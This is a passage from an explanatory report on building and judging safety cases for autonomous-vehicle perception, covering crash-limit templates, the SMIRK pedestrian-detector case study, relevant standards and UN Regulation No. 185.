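Zhao and colleagues point to more careful versions of this argument that use conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete probability distribution for the pfs, which nobody can justify in detail. The conservative version needs only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the pfs is below one in a million, and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with that belief and the test results. It can support stronger claims than testing alone, but the developer has to justify the initial belief, and Zhao and colleagues describe finding suitable beliefs for autonomous vehicles as an open problem.

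## The safety case and what regulators accept

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A failure estimate depends on assumptions about the traffic, the simulator and the software version. The safety case sets out these assumptions and the evidence for each, because whoever decides whether a car may drive on public roads needs to see them.

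A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector reports pedestrians at 28 metres or more". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record that supports a claim. The argument explains why the evidence, or smaller claims, are enough to establish a larger claim. Developers often draw the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *The missing link* follows the computer scientist John Rushby's rule that, inside the tree, the smaller claims must logically imply the larger one. The uncertainty of generalising from tests then appears only at the bottom, where a reader can find it.

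### A case for the crossing at dusk

A workable safety claim limits the rate of avoidable collisions with crossing pedestrians in the vehicle's ODD, for example to one in ten million crossings. Claiming that the vehicle never hits a crossing pedestrian would be too strong, because some collisions are unavoidable and no number of tests can rule out every collision. The perception system must first detect the pedestrian at 28 metres or more, the distance worked out earlier for the planner that needs the earliest detection.

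| Claim | Evidence | Contribution of the three kinds of testing |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis includes every important way the car could endanger the pedestrian | STPA, accident reports | None |
| The car stops in time whenever perception meets its requirements | Closed-loop tests with perception errors | Adversarial testing can disprove this |
| The detector meets the 28-metre requirement in each listed condition | Tests of each condition | Hazard-based testing |
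| Combinations of listed conditions rarely cause late detections | Searches, then random sampling | Adversarial testing finds counterexamples but no rate |
| Unlisted conditions rarely cause late detections | Searches, road data | Novelty-based testing may find some, but can't show that few remain |
| The assumed frequency of each condition is right | Weather records, recorded drives | None |
| The simulator is accurate enough for detection distances | Matched recordings, track tests | None |
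| The cars in service match the version tested | Change records, monitoring | None |

The simulator claim needs a figure for the simulator's error in each condition. Suppose the detector first reports the pedestrian at 31 metres in simulated rain. If real rain delays detection by another five metres, the real detection distance is 26 metres and the car fails the requirement.

Writing out the case also shows that the 28-metre requirement assumes braking at 5 m/s² or more. On the slippery road used earlier, the car can manage only about 2.9 m/s², so it can't stop within 28 metres from 50 km/h. It would have to slow to about 40 km/h, and the developer would need another claim, with its own evidence, that the car recognises a slippery road.

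### From a crash limit to a miss rate

*The missing link* offers a template, called ISCaP, for connecting a limit on crashes to the performance of a detector. For each dangerous situation, it multiplies three probabilities and adds up the results:

crash probability ≤ residual + Σ (exposure × misperception × crash)

Exposure is how often the situation occurs. Misperception is the chance that the detector then makes a harmful sequence of errors, and the last factor is the chance that those errors end in a crash. The residual covers situations nobody listed.

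The worked example uses PointPillars, the lidar detector, in a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h:

1. The calculation assumes a stopped vehicle at every intersection, one every 500 metres.
2. Simulation showed that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, can cause a crash. The tracker needs nine consecutive misses to lose a vehicle, so the detector has to miss it in at least 14 frames.
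3. In KITTI recordings, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of frames from crowded scenes. A margin for sampling error raises these figures to 6.7% and 11%.
4. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common crowded scenes are, this gives about 1 in 10,000.
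5. The calculation assumes that every such sequence ends in a crash.

The result is a cautious upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, which is equivalent to one crash every 5,000 km if there is an intersection every 500 metres. Although this is a limit and not an estimate, no regulator could accept it as proof of safety.

The calculation is more useful for deciding what to do next. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit, even though the detector missed vehicles slightly less often in them, because the sample contained only 67 crowded frames. With 1,479 crowded frames, as many as in the ordinary sample, and the same 4.5% miss rate, the limit would have fallen to about one crash in 44,000 km. The quickest way to strengthen this case is therefore to collect more data from crowded scenes, without changing the detector.

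*The missing link* suggests using CV-HAZOP to find further conditions for splitting the miss rate, so hazard-based testing fits directly into the template. Retraining the detector changes only the miss rates per frame, so the developer can keep the rest of the argument.

The weakest step is the assumption that misses are independent. *The missing link* acknowledges that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector persistently misses one of every 1,000 stopped vehicles, the chance of a harmful sequence is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit.

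The example leaves the residual blank. One suggestion is to use NHTSA's catalogue of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and treat the other 0.6% as the residual. But the catalogue describes crashes by human drivers, so the 0.6% doesn't account for perception errors that people don't make, such as mistaking a row of bins for a vehicle.

### SMIRK: a published case for a pedestrian detector

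Few developers publish a complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the perception component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, which calls for 34 pieces of documentation.

SMIRK's ODD is a country road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The crossing at dusk is far outside this ODD. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images that differ too much from the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. If the image passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

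Engineers who had not worked on the detector tested it on 208,884 images of people and objects that were absent from the training data. These are the results with the safety cage switched on:

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
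| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 2.3% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | At most 12.8 cm |
| Processing speed | At least 10 frames a second | At least 19 frames a second |

SMIRK failed its fourth requirement as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it met every requirement. The fourth is that 99% of sequences must contain no more than one miss, but the test allowed 3% to contain more.

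The safety cage caused that failure. Without it, only 0.13% of sequences had two or more misses. Within 80 metres, the cage reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but increased missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, and 92% were of one figure, a male construction worker. The training images included no construction workers, so the cage probably rejected him because of his clothes. It also keeps rejecting anything it has rejected once. The project's log of known errors covers distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not the construction worker.

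Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen to cover every pair of parameter values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and barely slowed down. Both runs count as passes because the requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent. A claim that the car doesn't hit pedestrians would need further requirements, for example on its speed.

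SMIRK also never braked for cones, cubes or other simple shapes in the 13 scenarios that tested them. Repeating all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% produced no failures either. But even if the 25 pedestrian scenarios had been drawn at random from traffic, 25 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the case. The simulated countryside contains almost nothing that a detector could mistake for a person, and every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The tests followed a fixed grid, and the team left searching for failures to future work, so the case contains no adversarial evidence. The hazard analysis assumes that a driver can brake if SMIRK misses someone, so a driverless car would need a much stricter limit on missed pedestrians.

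### What the standards leave to the developer

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, separates known dangerous scenarios from unknown ones. As Borg and colleagues summarise it, developers first verify that the system copes with the known scenarios. They then search for unknown ones, add any they find to the known list, and estimate how likely the car is to meet those still unknown. They can stop when the remaining risk is small enough. Adversarial and novelty-based searches help find unknown scenarios, but the estimate has to come from tests that represent real traffic.

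"Small enough" has no fixed value. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles that developers can use to set one. One is that the new system should be at least as safe as what it replaces, and another is that its risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. A car that is twice as safe as human drivers meets the first principle, but could fail the second if a cheap extra sensor would prevent many of the remaining crashes. Developers then turn the principle they choose into targets for each class of scenario.

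Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm also warn against skipping components that ISO 26262 treats as uncritical. Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Its perception software had the lowest rating because the driver remains responsible, but the software could still create a hazard by mistaking an unsuitable road for a suitable one.

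Three other documents cover related ground:

- ISO 34502 describes a process for scenario-based evaluation. It groups critical scenarios by whether the difficulty lies in perception, in the surrounding traffic or in controlling the vehicle.
- ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for components that contain AI models, including guidance on their training data. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard.
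- UL 4600 requires a safety case, an independent assessment and measurements in service. It has long lists of topics to consider but sets no number of test miles.

None of the four is a law in itself, and none gives a number of passed scenarios at which every developer may stop.

### Binding rules and guidance

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted an international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is now UN Regulation No. 185. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the draft as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks.

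| Rules | Legal status | Virtual testing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted, and binding after it enters into force in countries that apply it | Simulators must meet credibility criteria |
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Takes effect only through national rules | One of three parts, with track and road tests |
| UN guidance document | Draft from May 2026, with no new obligations | Explains how to assess credibility |
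| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | The manufacturer has to show that its simulation tools are credible |
| US federal practice | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | No federal approval of the simulator before launch |

UN Regulation No. 185 could not enter into force before late December 2026, because countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation after they receive notice of it. UN News (2026) reports that the rules require credible virtual test tools and audited safety management over the system's whole life. The draft guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, explains how to assess a simulator's credibility.

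In the EU regulation, that assessment covers how the manufacturer manages, checks and validates its simulation tools, and how uncertain their results are. A developer therefore could not rely on the slider marked "heavy rain" without evidence that it affects the detector much as real heavy rain does.

The Global Technical Regulation is a parallel text for countries such as the United States that don't use the UN approval system. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country has to implement it through its own rules. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the US representative said her country intended to publish the draft for public comment, and China's representative described a national regulation that adds more detailed provisions. Until the United States has such rules, its federal oversight depends mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls,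 like those for Waymo's collisions with gates and chains.

The January 2026 draft requires a system to drive at the level of "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This benchmark is sensible for the crossing at dusk, because such a driver would slow down beside parked cars in the rain. However, it specifies no collision rate or detection distance, so two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case. Fixed tests would make decisions more consistent, but a developer could tune the car to pass them.

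### Can a safety case stop a launch?

Critics of safety cases say developers often decide a system is safe and then look for evidence to support the decision. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that people asked to show a system is safe tend to overlook signs that it isn't. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed an aircraft with decades of service was safe.

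Supporters reply that a written limit makes a bad result harder to excuse. SMIRK's detector is a modest example. Without the safety cage, it exceeded the false-positive limit in both rounds of testing, so the developers could not claim success for the detector alone. But the written 99% requirement did not constrain them, because the test used a weaker limit.

Independent review is the usual safeguard, but SMIRK's separate test team also concluded that the system met all its requirements. The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, who failed to catch its faults. Reviewers are more useful if they can run their own searches in the developer's simulator, because they then don't depend on the developer's choice of tests. Someone also has to be accountable for the result, but Borg and colleagues found that their industry partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything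 that might suggest liability, and the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

A second safeguard is to write down defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For SMIRK, one defeater could have been "the safety cage rejects real people in unfamiliar clothes". The test team already had the data to check this, and would have found the problem with the construction worker by comparing misses with and without the cage for each type of pedestrian. Like hazard lists, defeaters are limited to what somebody thinks of. Adversarial and novelty-based searches can help, because any failure they find that also occurs on the road is a counterexample to a claim.

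Monitoring in service can test the safety case after launch. Suppose the developer claims that the detector reports at most one in 10,000 visible pedestrians after the 28-metre mark. A fleet that passes 100,000 pedestrians a week should record no more than about ten late detections. Thirty in one week would be strong evidence against the claim, probably long before there were enough collisions to show a problem. The developer has to exclude people who stepped out from behind a van, since the claim covers only visible pedestrians. The log also omits pedestrians whom the car never detects. People or a slower, more accurate detector can find some of them by checking a sample of the raw recordings.

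Monitoring constrains the developer only if the safety case specifies, before launch, how many late detections are too many and what the developer must do if that limit is exceeded, such as ending service at dusk until the fault is fixed. A developer who sets the limit after seeing the data can choose one above the number observed.
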